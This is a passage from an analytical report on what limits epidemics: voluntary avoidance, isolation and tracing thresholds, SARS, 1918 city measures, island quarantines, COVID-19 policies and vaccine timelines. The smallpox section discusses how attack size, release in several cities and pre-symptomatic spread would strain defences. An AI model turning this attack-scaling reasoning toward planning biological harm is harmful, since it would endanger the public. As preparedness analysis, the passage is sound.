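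Part of the gap was probably due to a modelling error unrelated to the response. Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2015) found that cases in many districts grew more slowly than exponentially from early on, although the regional total looked exponential. Ebola spreads mostly through families, carers and funerals, so each cluster soon runs short of new people to infect. In the growth-and-stopping model, damage that grows like a power of time has a far thinner tail than damage that grows exponentially. If this was the main reason for the gap, the epidemic would have fallen well short of 1.4 million cases even with a weaker response. Nobody can reliably estimate how much each factor contributed, because burials, beds and avoidance all changed within the same few weeks.

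Avoidance also did harm, because many people stayed away from hospitals for fear of catching Ebola there. Parpia and colleagues (2016) calculated that a 50% drop in access to health care would have caused about 10,600 additional deaths from malaria, HIV and tuberculosis, almost as many as Ebola itself caused.

### What people know and how long they act on it

Ebola patients are visibly ill, so people could often tell whom to avoid. Newer models suggest that knowing this matters more than general alarm. *Modeling adaptive forward-looking behavior in epidemics on networks* (Nemati Fard, Starnini and Tizzoni, 2023) simulates people who weigh the benefits of social life against the risk of infection. In one version, everyone knows how common the disease is in the whole population, and in the other, they know which of their own contacts have it. With an R0 of 3, both kinds of knowledge lowered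 the peak by about the same amount. But when people strongly feared infection, local knowledge almost suppressed the epidemic, while general knowledge reduced the total number of infections only slightly.

The difference comes from when people react. People who know only the overall prevalence don't think the risk is worth avoiding until many others have caught the disease, while people who know that a friend has it can avoid that friend when cases are still rare. Nemati Fard and colleagues assumed that people learn of each infection immediately, and they expect a delay to weaken the local response considerably. They did not fit the model to data.

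It may also matter who takes precautions. *Epidemic paradox induced by awareness driven network dynamics* (Kolok, Ódor and colleagues, 2025) models a disease that leaves no immunity, so the number of infected people settles at a steady level. When susceptible people protected themselves, this number was proportional to the population. When only infected people took precautions, and reduced transmission more if they had more infected contacts, the number grew more slowly than the population. Larger populations therefore had a smaller share of people infected. For example, if the number grew as the population to the power 0.7, a population a thousand times larger would have only about 126 times as many infected people.

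A plausible explanation is that a few people in these networks have very many contacts, and if they don't protect themselves, they become infected, which warns everyone around them. When these people protect themselves instead, the warning disappears and infection circulates among the many people with fewer contacts. The effect requires very uneven networks, and it appeared in only 5 of the 17 real networks that Kolok and colleagues tested, including those of Flickr and GitHub users. Networks of physical contact are usually more even than those. The result also concerns the steady number of infected people, not the final size of a single wave or the number of deaths.

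Early warning can backfire if people are willing to respond only once. *The nexus between disease surveillance, adaptive human behavior and epidemic containment* (Espinoza, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) models an outbreak in which detection triggers an emergency declaration, news of the danger spreads from person to person, and those who hear it take precautions for about ten days on average. When health authorities detected the disease very early and the news spread quickly, people stopped taking precautions before many of them were at risk, and a large epidemic followed. Total infections were lower when the response came somewhat later, but higher again when it came very late. With quarantine but no behavioural response, earlier detection was always better. The result is therefore a reason to avoid using up public patience early, but it doesn't weaken the case for surveillance. The effect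 would probably disappear if people were willing to take precautions again whenever cases rose.

Whether changes in behaviour can end an epidemic seems to depend on whether caution lasts. In *Analysis of an epidemic model with awareness decay on regular random networks*, Juher, Kiss and Saldaña (2014) modelled a disease that leaves no immunity, in which people who meet an infected person may become alert and so harder to infect. If alertness is permanent and spreads fast enough, the epidemic dies out. Suppose an infected person would infect three others on average if nobody were alert, but only half a person if everyone were. In their formula, the epidemic ends if each infected person also alerts at least two others, and by the time it ends at least 80% of the population is alert. If alertness fades, however slowly, it can no longer end the epidemic in this way, and infections oscillate around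 a permanent level instead. Juher and colleagues mention that people in Hong Kong became less careful about masks and handwashing after the SARS outbreak of 2003.

In *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness*, Mohammed and Alsammani (2026) modelled an epidemic in which frightened people withdraw from contact until fatigue brings them back. Awareness reduced the long-term share of infected people by 73%, from 5.8% to 1.6%, but could not eliminate the disease because concern faded as infections fell. The result depended on how quickly fatigue set in relative to how strongly people reacted. A constant source of information, independent of current infections, could end the epidemic. But the 73% reduction assumes an unrealistic birth rate that replaces 2% of the population every day. Mohammed and Alsammani warn that with human birth rates and plausible fatigue, the long-term effect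 largely disappears and only the changes to the epidemic's waves remain.

People can also become careless by copying others. *The coevolution of contagion and behavior with increasing and decreasing awareness* simulates people who imitate neighbours taking few precautions and receive messages that lower their guard. The outcome was sometimes worse than in a population that had never been aware of the disease.

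### When avoidance fails

Avoidance works best against a disease like Ebola, which is frightening, visible and contagious only after symptoms appear. When an infection spreads before symptoms, people lack the local knowledge that was so effective in the network model. He et al. (2020) estimated that 44% of people infected by COVID-19 patients caught the virus before the patient felt ill. People could still react to the overall number of cases, but that kind of awareness was weaker.

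HIV is the extreme case of a disease spreading before people know to change their behaviour, because it takes about ten years on average to cause AIDS in untreated people. The epidemiologist Jonathan Mann later estimated that between 100,000 and 300,000 people had the virus by 1980, the year before doctors described the first AIDS cases. If infections double every year, they grow about a thousandfold during a ten-year delay, before deaths can alert anyone. Sexual behaviour did change once people knew the risk, but more than 40 million people have since died. HIV spreads slowly enough to leave decades for a response. A pathogen that combined a delay of even a few months with the speed of a respiratory virus would infect almost everyone it could reach before the first deaths.

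Many people also can't afford to stay at home. Weill and colleagues (2020) used phone-location data to show that, after US states declared emergencies, people in rich areas reduced their movements much more than people in poor areas. In a simple model, people normally mix at random, a share q of the population can't reduce its contacts, and everyone else avoids all contact. Rt among those who can't withdraw is then R0 × q. At an R0 of 3, the epidemic continues if q is more than a third. If q is 40%, Rt is 1.2, and the epidemic infects about 31% of that group, or 13% of the whole population. Fear of a deadlier disease would reduce q, but some people would still have to supply food, water and electricity.

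Frightened people may also run away. *Coupled Contagion Dynamics of Fear and Disease* (Epstein and colleagues, 2008) models fear as a second infection that people catch from the sick and from other frightened people. In the model, people who hid at home slowed the disease, but a second wave began when their fear wore off and they came out too early. Those who fled carried the disease with them, and even a small amount of flight greatly changed the course of the epidemic. At an R0 of 3, each infected person who arrives somewhere new has a two-thirds chance of starting a large epidemic, so ten such arrivals are practically certain to start at least one.

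In September 1994, an outbreak of pneumonic plague in the Indian city of Surat caused several hundred thousand people, including many of the city's private doctors, to leave within days. The epidemics feared in the places they fled to did not occur, and the official toll was below 60 deaths. Antibiotics work against plague if patients get them early, and pneumonic plague usually spreads only through close contact with people who are already very ill. The outcome in Surat is therefore reassuring about plague but provides little evidence about diseases that spread easily before symptoms appear. People fleeing to remote areas could carry such a disease to the isolated communities that would otherwise have had the best chance of escaping it.

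## Quarantine, contact tracing and closed borders

Voluntary caution requires nearly everybody to see fewer people, and it tends to hold Rt near 1 without ending the epidemic. Health authorities can instead isolate the sick, trace their contacts, and quarantine those contacts until the danger has passed. If they find enough infected people early enough, Rt falls below 1 while almost everyone else carries on as usual.

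### When isolation and tracing work

In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) conclude that two numbers largely determine whether isolation and contact tracing can control an outbreak. They are R0 and θ (theta), the share of transmission that comes from people who have no symptoms yet or never develop any. Isolating people once they show symptoms can't prevent those infections.

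Let ε be the effectiveness of isolation. It is 1 if every patient stops infecting others as soon as symptoms appear, and 0.75 if isolation prevents three quarters of the infections that patients would cause from then on. Then

Rt = R0 × (1 − ε + εθ).

With perfect isolation, Rt is R0 × θ, so the outbreak dies out if θ is less than 1/R0, meaning that the average infected person infects fewer than one other before falling ill.

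*Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing* (Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues, 2020) estimated both numbers for the virus that causes COVID-19. The table applies the formula to the paper's central estimates and to illustrative values for three other diseases. The values for SARS and smallpox and the θ for influenza lie within the ranges that Fraser and colleagues gave.

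| Disease | R0 | θ | 1/R0 | Rt, perfect isolation | Rt, 90% effective | Rt, 75% effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 3 | 11% | 33% | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Smallpox | 6 | 10% | 17% | 0.60 | 1.14 | 1.95 |
| Pandemic influenza | 2 | 40% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| COVID-19 | 2 | 62% | 50% | 1.24 | 1.32 | 1.43 |

SARS is easy to control because its patients infect few people before they are visibly ill. Smallpox is more contagious, so isolation has to be nearly perfect. For COVID-19, even perfect isolation would have left Rt above 1.

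Fraser and colleagues rated influenza very difficult to control, but it looks easier in the table. Their only limit on its R0 was a maximum of 21, from an outbreak in a boys' boarding school in 1978, while most later estimates for the 1918 pandemic are between 2 and 3. With an R0 of 3, Rt would be 1.2 even with perfect isolation. Infections during any delay before isolation also count towards θ. People with influenza are contagious for only three or four days, so someone who finishes the working day before going home has already lost much of the time in which isolation could prevent infections.

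The COVID-19 estimates are uncertain too. Ferretti and colleagues' range for θ starts at 50%, which is the threshold for an R0 of 2. Many other estimates put R0 closer to 3, which would lower the threshold to about 33%, below nearly every estimate of θ.

Contact tracing can prevent some of the infections that isolation misses, because it reaches people before they fall ill. In Fraser and colleagues' simulations, tracing reduced transmission by up to a further factor of four when isolation was at least 90% effective, and the two together controlled smallpox even at an R0 of 10. But they assumed that tracers found every contact immediately, whereas real tracers miss people and take days. *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, a review, describes a model in which tracing 71% of contacts was enough to bring an Rt of 3 below 1, assuming that tracers reached all of those contacts before they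 infected anyone. In another model, by Hellewell and colleagues, isolation and tracing alone failed to control most plausible outbreaks within three months.

Investigators can estimate θ from the first few hundred cases, early enough to help governments choose a strategy. But the estimate can be too high in a growing epidemic. Many infected people caught the disease recently, so transmission early in an infection is over-represented. Ferretti and colleagues calculated that a true θ of 62% would have looked like 68% in China. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues point out in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* that θ also seems to rise when patients isolate faster, so an increase can mean the response is working.

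### Small outbreaks or very large ones

Whether Rt is slightly below or slightly above 1 greatly affects the size of an outbreak. If control measures hold Rt at 0.8, an outbreak with 100 cases ends after about 500, and at 0.9 it ends after about 1,000. If Rt stays at 1.1 and nothing else changes, the final-size equation gives a total of 18% of the population infected, or 1.4 billion people worldwide.

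Limited capacity widens this gap. Contreras, Dehning and colleagues (2021), in *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate*, modelled a country of 80 million people, based on Germany, where about 4,000 infected travellers arrived, most of them within a week. When tracers could handle 718 new cases a day, the outbreak subsided. At 470 a day, cases exceeded their capacity and the epidemic took off, although the virus and people's behaviour were the same. Smaller influxes could also set off an epidemic if each arrived before cases had returned to normal after the last.

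Contreras and colleagues modelled a slow relaxation by raising the number of people whom each undetected case infected from 1.8 to 2. Cases crept up for about 100 days until tracers could no longer keep up, the saturation described earlier, and then rose steeply. Thompson and colleagues note that the effectiveness of gathering limits and mask rules depends much less on the number of cases, but these measures burden society more because they apply to everyone.

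Tracing therefore tends to stop potentially large outbreaks while they are very small, but it does little to shrink those that escape. If it contains nine in ten of these outbreaks, large epidemics become ten times rarer, but the remaining ones are as big as before. They are also likely to be the hardest to stop in other ways, because the pathogens that escape tracing are those that spread fast and without symptoms.

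The three new coronaviruses of this century fit this pattern. SARS and MERS each killed fewer than about 1,000 people, while COVID-19 has killed more than 7 million by official counts. Three diseases are a small sample, though, and MERS spreads poorly between people anyway. The pattern applies to infections but not necessarily to deaths. The 2009 influenza pandemic infected a large share of the world's population but killed only about 150,000 to 575,000 people, because the virus was mild.

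When R0 is close to 1, outcomes split less sharply between small and large outbreaks. *Quantifying H5N1 outbreak potential and control effectiveness in high-risk agricultural populations* modelled bird flu among farm workers, with an R0 of 1.1 and 40% of infections causing no symptoms. Tracing 40% of contacts and isolating those with symptoms reduced the largest simulated outbreak from 5,705 cases to under 1,000, and the average from 41 to fewer than 10.

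### SARS in 2003

SARS spread to 29 countries and territories before health authorities stopped it. The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* (2015) lists 8,096 cases and 774 deaths. The first patient fell ill on 16 November 2002. On 5 July 2003, WHO announced that the last known chain of transmission had been broken. This was nearly eight months after the first case, but only a little over four months after the virus began to spread by air travel. In 20 of the 29 places, every case was imported. Mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Canada and Singapore had 98% of all cases.

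Health workers had time to act against SARS because the amount of virus in patients peaked between five and ten days after they fell ill, and detailed studies found no confirmed case of transmission from someone without symptoms. Quarantining healthy contacts therefore prevented few infections directly. Hsieh, King and colleagues (2005) concluded in *Quarantine for SARS, Taiwan* that quarantine helped in Taiwan by speeding up the detection of cases, so that patients infected fewer people.

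SARS was only narrowly contained in 2003. Taiwan had only 23 cases in its first month, but then infection control lapsed in a single hospital and the disease spread into the community, according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2003). David Heymann of WHO said that the last chain of transmission had ended "just in time", with health systems at every major site stretched to their limits. *Battling 21st-Century Scourges with a 14th-Century Toolbox* (Cetron and Simone, 2004) reports that Toronto officials recommended quarantine for 30,000 people and had to issue only 27 enforcement orders. That is about 120 people in quarantine for each probable case in Canada. At the same ratio, 1,000 new cases a day would put another 120,000 people into quarantine every day.

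Containment also had to succeed everywhere, because infected travellers would have kept arriving from any place that failed. If each of the five worst-affected places had an independent 90% chance of stopping its outbreak, the chance that all five would succeed was only 59%.

### Preventing superspreading events

Luck helped against SARS, because a few patients caused most of the infections and most patients infected nobody. The dispersion parameter, k, measures this unevenness. It is smaller when transmission is more uneven, and the usual estimate for SARS is 0.16. With that k and an R0 of 3, about 62% of patients infect nobody, and an outbreak that starts from one case dies out by chance about 76% of the time, even without any response. If patients were equally contagious but stayed infectious for randomly varying lengths of time, the chance would be one in three.

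By this calculation, the chance that all 27 imported cases in the United States would die out by luck alone was less than 1 in 1,000. However, American laboratories confirmed the virus in only eight of those patients, and eight cases would all die out by luck about 11% of the time. The American record is therefore weaker evidence that isolation worked than it first appears.

Because transmission is uneven, governments can also use measures that are less disruptive than general distancing. *Chopping the tail* (Kain, Childs and colleagues, 2020) fitted a model to COVID-19 in five American urban areas and removed the periods in which individuals were most contagious, as a ban on crowded indoor events might do. Removing the top 0.15% of four-hour periods held Rt at 1 in a fully susceptible population, even with people moving around as much as before the pandemic. If the ban worked only half the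 time, 30% to 45% of people would also have to stay at home, compared with the usual 20% to 22%.

In practice, nobody can pick out the most contagious 0.15% of periods in advance. Kain and colleagues modelled a ban on risky events by simply removing those periods, using a dispersion parameter from SARS. Thompson and colleagues add that the risk is hard to identify because it depends partly on the person and partly on the setting. Still, a ban on large gatherings isn't limited by the number of cases, so it could keep working after contact tracers are overwhelmed.

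### American cities in 1918

When influenza reached American cities in the autumn of 1918, many closed schools, churches and theatres. In 2007, three research groups compared the cities' death rates. Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch studied 17 cities and found that those that took several measures early had peak death rates about 50% lower than the others, but total deaths only about 20% lower. Markel and colleagues studied 43 cities and also found fewer deaths where measures started earlier and lasted longer, though the correlations with total deaths were moderate, at a little under 0.4.

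St. Louis and Philadelphia are the standard comparison from the 1918 influenza pandemic. St. Louis imposed broad restrictions two days after its first reported civilian cases, while Philadelphia waited more than two weeks and held a large parade in the meantime. Philadelphia's weekly death rate peaked at about 257 per 100,000, roughly eight times the peak of 31 in St. Louis. Its total death rate through December was only about twice as high, at 719 per 100,000 against 347.

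Total deaths fell less than peak deaths because most cities lifted their measures within weeks, when many people were still susceptible. Hatchett and colleagues found that no city had a second wave while its main measures were in place, but several had one after lifting them. Bootsma and Ferguson estimated that the measures reduced total deaths by perhaps 10% to 30%, and that many cities started too late and stopped too early. Their results also suggested that people reduced contact on their own when deaths were high, so some of the apparent benefit may have come from voluntary distancing.

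Without a vaccine, even perfectly timed temporary measures could in theory prevent only the overshoot, meaning the infections that occur after the population reaches herd immunity. At an R0 of 2, the overshoot is about 37% of infections. If the measures end before herd immunity is reached, the epidemic can resume.

Later studies have given reasons for doubt. Barro, an economist, reanalysed the city data in 2020 and found that the measures had lowered peak death rates but had no statistically significant effect on total deaths, probably because they lasted only about a month on average. Clay, Lewis and Severnini (2019) found that infant mortality before the pandemic, illiteracy and coal-fired electricity generation together accounted for about half of the variation in excess deaths between 438 cities. Cities that acted early could have differed from the others in these respects.

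With a tail exponent (alpha) of 0.71, even cutting deaths by 30% in every epidemic would make epidemics above any given death toll only about 22% rarer. Lowering an epidemic's peak can save more lives than this suggests if it keeps hospitals from collapsing, but hospitals in 1918 had few effective treatments.

### Islands that closed their borders

Some islands kept the same virus out altogether. In American Samoa, the US Navy guarded the main port and islanders watched the coast. *Paradise Locked* (McLane, 2013) describes the territory as the largest known state to avoid any deaths from the pandemic. In Western Samoa, less than 50 kilometres away, the New Zealand administrator allowed the steamship *Talune* to land without quarantine and rejected an offer of medical help from American Samoa. About 8,500 people died there, or 22% of the population, according to NZHistory, a New Zealand government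 history site. At the same death rate, about 1,800 of American Samoa's roughly 8,000 people would have died.

*Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) compared 11 places in the region. The four that used strict maritime quarantine to delay or exclude the virus had lower excess death rates than those without quarantine. The places also differed in isolation, wealth and earlier exposure to influenza, so quarantine may not explain the whole difference. But the two Samoas were closely related societies with such different outcomes that quarantine almost certainly mattered a great deal.

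Most other maritime quarantines in 1918 failed. *Back to the Future*, a review of the pandemic's lessons, attributes this to governments acting after the virus had already arrived or to people without symptoms carrying it past the inspectors. In Cape Nome, Alaska, a health officer ended the quarantine of a steamship's passengers early because none of them looked ill, and people in the town began to die of influenza, according to *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA*. The authorities in Fiji and Tahiti made the same mistake. Transmission before symptoms limits isolation, and it also defeats border screening for illness. Australia reduced this risk by holding ships from badly affected places for seven days even if nobody on board was sick, as *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures* describes.

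Partly closing a border achieves little. If the epidemic abroad doubles every three days, blocking 90% of infected travellers delays the first arrivals by about ten days, and blocking 99% delays them by about 20. To keep infection out for months, a country has to stop almost everyone at the border or quarantine arrivals for longer than the disease's incubation period.

Success also depended on conditions that few places share. American Samoa had little trade, and McLane notes that its colonial government had absolute power and little oversight. By 2009, commercial flights could reach every Pacific island country and territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands. *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories* concluded that this made timely quarantine unrealistic for most of them. That conclusion was too pessimistic, because airlines can stop flying. Tonga, Kiribati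 and Samoa all kept COVID-19 from spreading in their communities until 2022.

### COVID-19 and the end of exclusion

New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners in March 2020 and required arriving citizens to spend two weeks in supervised isolation. With the help of lockdowns, it repeatedly eliminated the virus. By the middle of August 2021, 26 people there had died of COVID-19. Then the Delta variant, which had an R0 of perhaps 5 or more, began to spread in Auckland. At an R0 of 5, isolating people with symptoms is enough to stop the spread only if less than 20% of transmission occurs before symptoms. The government gave up on elimination in October, and the more contagious Omicron variant spread through the country early in 2022.

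Hong Kong's policy was similar, and it recorded only 213 deaths by the end of 2021. Omicron then killed about 9,000 people there within a few months. When the wave began, no more than about a quarter of people over 80 had received two vaccine doses, while in New Zealand more than 90% of older people had. Most of those who died in Hong Kong were elderly and unvaccinated, and overloaded hospitals probably raised the toll.

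Excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, can be compared without relying on how doctors record causes of death. Hong Kong had roughly a fifth more deaths in 2022 than in 2021, or around 1,400 extra per million people, and New Zealand had about a tenth more, or around 700 extra per million. This comparison is crude because both populations were ageing and closed borders had also kept out influenza, which made deaths in New Zealand unusually low in 2021. Plank and colleagues (2025) used a better baseline and estimated that New Zealand's total deaths from 2020 to 2023 were within about 1% of the number expected without a pandemic.

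Mainland China abandoned its zero-COVID policy in December 2022, when many old people had not had booster doses. Xiao and colleagues (2023) estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in the following two months (range 0.7 to 4.4 million). Keeping the virus out gave New Zealand and Hong Kong about two years to vaccinate people, and mainland China nearly three. The outcome depended largely on how many vulnerable people they vaccinated in that time. Hong Kong had few deaths before Omicron, so many elderly people there may have seen little reason to get vaccinated.

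Keeping a disease out can greatly reduce deaths in the places that manage it, but it caps the global toll only if the rest of the world also contains the disease or a vaccine arrives. Without a vaccine, a country must keep the disease out indefinitely, which is much harder, though people would have a stronger reason to accept this if the disease were deadlier.

### Models of a smallpox attack

Natural outbreaks usually start with one or a few cases, and many die out by chance or end when contact tracers find the people exposed. An attacker could infect many people at once and skip this stage. With an R0 of 3, infecting 1,000 people with smallpox has the same effect as about three months of undetected spread from one person, since each generation of cases takes about two weeks.

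The table shows how total cases depend on the size of the attack and the delay before control begins. The simple calculation behind it assumes that each case infects an average of three others until control begins and 0.5 afterwards.

| Generations of spread before control | 10 people infected at first | 1,000 people infected at first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 7,000 |
| 2 | 220 | 22,000 |
| 3 | 670 | 67,000 |

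Each extra generation of delay roughly triples the toll, and starting with a hundred times as many cases leads to a hundred times as many in the end. The calculation assumes that control works equally well however many cases there are.

Gani and Leach (2001) estimated how fast smallpox would spread today, using data from historical epidemics and 30 outbreaks in twentieth-century Europe. They put R0 between 3.5 and 6 and concluded that cases would rise fairly quickly before control measures began, because few people are still immune now that routine vaccination has ended.

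Kaplan, Craft and Wein (2002) simulated an attack that infected 1,000 people in a city of 10 million, with an R0 of 3. Under the US policy at the time, health workers would isolate patients and trace and vaccinate their contacts. Because there were a limited number of vaccinators, contacts queued while the disease spread, and the simulated attack caused about 367,000 cases and 110,000 deaths. Vaccinating the whole city as soon as officials recognized the attack reduced this to about 1,830 cases and 560 deaths. Mass vaccination doesn't require tracing contacts, so the queue doesn't grow with the outbreak.

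Halloran, Longini and colleagues (2002) simulated a much smaller attack, with one to five initial cases in a community of 2,000 people. Without existing immunity, immediate mass vaccination contained the outbreak better than targeted vaccination, but its advantage shrank with delay. Targeted vaccination prevented more cases per dose, which would matter if vaccine were scarce or its side effects serious.

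Fraser and colleagues objected that both models assumed far too much transmission before symptoms, which made tracing look less effective than it would be. With a θ below 20%, they expected isolation and tracing to control smallpox readily. But their own model doesn't limit how many contacts tracers can reach, and that limit is why tracing did poorly in Kaplan, Craft and Wein's simulation. Even if Fraser and colleagues are right about θ, tracing could therefore work well against ten cases and fail against 1,000.

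Past outbreaks suggest that governments can contain a disease that arrives with only a few infected people. In 1972, a pilgrim brought smallpox back to Yugoslavia, and doctors took about a month to recognize it. The government stopped the outbreak with strict quarantines and about 18 million vaccinations, after 175 cases and 35 deaths. But most Yugoslavs had already been vaccinated against smallpox, and the country had enough vaccine for almost everyone. Defences would be weaker against an attacker who released the virus in several cities or chose a disease that spreads before symptoms appear.

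## Emergency production of medicines and the collapse of response capacity

Caution, quarantine and closed borders can delay an epidemic, and emergency production of medicines during that delay can permanently reduce deaths. But an epidemic can grow bad enough to kill, exhaust or frighten away the people who run the response, and then the stopping rate falls as damage grows.

### From a genetic sequence to an injection

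Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Britain authorized a vaccine 326 days later. Vaccines had usually taken around ten years to develop, and the previous record was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

| Day | Date in 2020 | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the genome |
| 2 | 13 January | Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settle the design of their vaccine |
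| 27 | 7 February | Moderna finishes its first batch for human trials |
| 65 | 16 March | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
| 198 | 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech start their large efficacy trials |
| 303 | 9 November | Pfizer and BioNTech announce their first efficacy results |
| 326 | 2 December | Britain authorizes the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine |
| 332 | 8 December | A patient in Britain receives the first dose outside a trial |

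The design took two days because researchers had already spent years studying related coronaviruses. They knew which protein on the virus's surface a vaccine should imitate and how to hold it in the right shape. The mRNA technology also helped. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions for making such a protein, so a manufacturer can adapt it to a new virus by changing the instructions and keeping the rest of the process. Researchers lack this kind of prior knowledge for many other families of viruses.

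Testing took about 80% of the 326 days. Small trials established the dose and looked for common side effects. In the efficacy trials, half the volunteers received a placebo, and researchers waited until enough people had caught the disease to compare the groups. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 people and based their final result on 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group. Those cases accumulated quickly because the virus was spreading fast in the United States. If infections had been ten times rarer, the trial would have needed ten times as many volunteers or ten times as long. This part of the response therefore speeds up as an epidemic grows. In Liberia in 2015, researchers planned an Ebola vaccine trial with about 28,000 people but stopped enrolling at 1,500 because the disease was disappearing.

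The US government shortened the rest of the process with Operation Warp Speed, a programme launched in May 2020 that spent more than $10 billion. A company normally builds a factory only after trials show that its vaccine works, because most candidates fail. Warp Speed paid companies to expand their factories during the trials and make millions of doses that they would have thrown away if the trials had failed, so taxpayers carried the extra financial risk. Companies also prepared sites for the large trials while the small ones were still running, but the vaccines still went through every stage of testing in volunteers. The programme backed three vaccine technologies, with two companies working on each, so that one failure would not stop everything. Pfizer refused development money but signed a $1.95 billion contract for 100 million doses, payable if regulators authorized the vaccine.

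Producing and delivering doses then became the bottleneck. American officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but only about 2.8 million had received a first dose by then.

Doctors can get a treatment much sooner if the drug already exists. The British RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020. Results announced 89 days later showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and by about a fifth among others who needed oxygen. Such a drug lowers the infection fatality rate but does not slow the spread.

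### The first year of COVID-19 vaccination

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, fitted a model of the epidemic to deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, and then ran it again without vaccines. Using excess deaths, they estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths between 8 December 2020 and 8 December 2021, or 63% of the COVID-19 deaths that would otherwise have occurred. Using only officially reported COVID-19 deaths, the estimate was 14.4 million. About four fifths of the prevented deaths were due to the direct protection of vaccinated people, and the rest to slower spread and less crowded hospitals.

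In the model, vaccines roughly halved the pandemic's death toll by the end of that year, to about 18 million, compared with 37.8 million without them. With alpha at 0.71, reducing the toll of every epidemic by the same proportion would make epidemics above any given size about 41% rarer.

The benefit was very uneven. The table gives the estimates based on excess deaths.

| Countries by income | Deaths prevented | Per 10,000 people | Per 10,000 doses |
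|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8.0 million | 66 | 46 |
| Upper-middle | 4.2 million | 37 | 34 |
| Lower-middle | 7.4 million | 22 | 30 |
| Low | 180,000 | 2.7 | 26 |

COVID-19 vaccines prevented 24 times as many deaths per person in high-income countries as in low-income ones, but less than twice as many per dose. Most of the gap is therefore because few doses reached low-income countries, where under 4% of people had been fully vaccinated by December 2021, compared with 69% in high-income countries. COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, had aimed for 20% coverage in the countries it supported. Watson and colleagues estimated that meeting this target would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries, but less than 1% more worldwide. Low-income countries have young populations and COVID-19 mostly killed old people, so unequal supply would cause far more deaths in an epidemic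 that killed children and young adults.

The estimate of 19.8 million lives saved depends on what would have happened without vaccines. Watson and colleagues assumed that people and governments would have behaved exactly as they did, even though many countries lifted restrictions because they had vaccines. Without vaccines, governments would probably have kept some restrictions, and fewer people would have died than Watson and colleagues estimated. Part of the vaccines' benefit was therefore that countries could reopen, rather than lives saved. Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) used more cautious assumptions about fatality rates and vaccine protection and estimated that vaccines prevented about 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024, an eighth as many over a much longer period. Vaccines saved millions of lives under either estimate, but how much they reduced the pandemic's death toll is uncertain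 by a factor of several.

### A vaccine in 100 days

In 2021, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a foundation that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, proposed shortening vaccine development to 100 days, and the G7 and G20 governments supported the proposal. *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024) estimates what this would have achieved in that pandemic. In its main scenario, vaccination begins on 20 April 2020, 232 days earlier than it actually did, and proceeds at the same pace as each country's real campaign.

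The earlier start would have prevented another 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021, or 57% of the excess deaths by then and about 36,000 for each day gained. More than half of these deaths were in lower-middle-income countries, many of which the Delta variant reached before vaccines did. Only 1.33 million were in high-income countries, which had already prevented most of the deaths they could. If governments had used the vaccines to lift restrictions sooner, the earlier start would have prevented 5.76 million deaths and given the average country 70 fewer days of restrictions. With restrictions unchanged, adding unlimited vaccine supplies and better health systems would have raised the 8.33 million to 11.01 million. Barnsley and colleagues consider this scenario unlikely, because governments with so much vaccine would have reopened sooner.

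CEPI paid for the study, but the researchers chose the design and scenarios. The main scenario also favors the mission because it assumes the whole vaccination campaign happens earlier, including the factory preparation that took companies most of 2020. It also assumes that countries would have restricted contact just as much while people were getting vaccinated. Those restrictions kept many people uninfected long enough to benefit from the vaccines.

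By 2026 the mission was well short of its goal. The *Fifth Implementation Report* from the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which monitors the mission, describes mixed progress in 2025. Countries adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, but cuts to health and research budgets and the closure of major US programmes disrupted work on vaccines, treatments and tests. In September 2026, CEPI (2026) announced $240 million in pledges from Norway and the United Kingdom, with continued support from Ethiopia, for its next five-year plan. Operation Warp Speed spent over forty times as much on COVID-19 alone.

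An Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2026 shows how far the world is from 100 days. The Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the virus behind most earlier Ebola epidemics, caused it. Scientists had known of the virus since a 2007 outbreak in Uganda, but when Congo declared the new outbreak in mid-May 2026, there was no approved vaccine and no candidate in human trials, according to BioSpace's *Moderna partners with CEPI on Ebola vaccine efforts amid outbreak in Africa*. Gavi's *The world's first Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine has entered human trials* (2026) reported that a candidate had reached human trials by late July. The first efficacy test of a vaccine designed for this virus began on 30 November, about 200 days after the declaration, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026).

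COVID-19 vaccines had reached the same stage on day 198, so knowing about the Bundibugyo virus for nearly two decades had saved no time. Far less money was available, because few people outside Central and East Africa were at risk. CEPI, for example, committed up to $58.5 million to Moderna's candidate, according to allAfrica's *Uganda Launches Africa's First MMA Ebola Vaccine Trial Amid Outbreak* (2026). Since October, researchers have also been testing Ervebo, which was made for the more common Ebola virus but protected some animals against Bundibugyo in laboratory studies. Development would probably have been faster if the victims had been wealthier or more widespread, as it was for COVID-19.

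### How many doublings fit into 100 days

Whether 100 days is fast enough depends on the doubling time of the disease.

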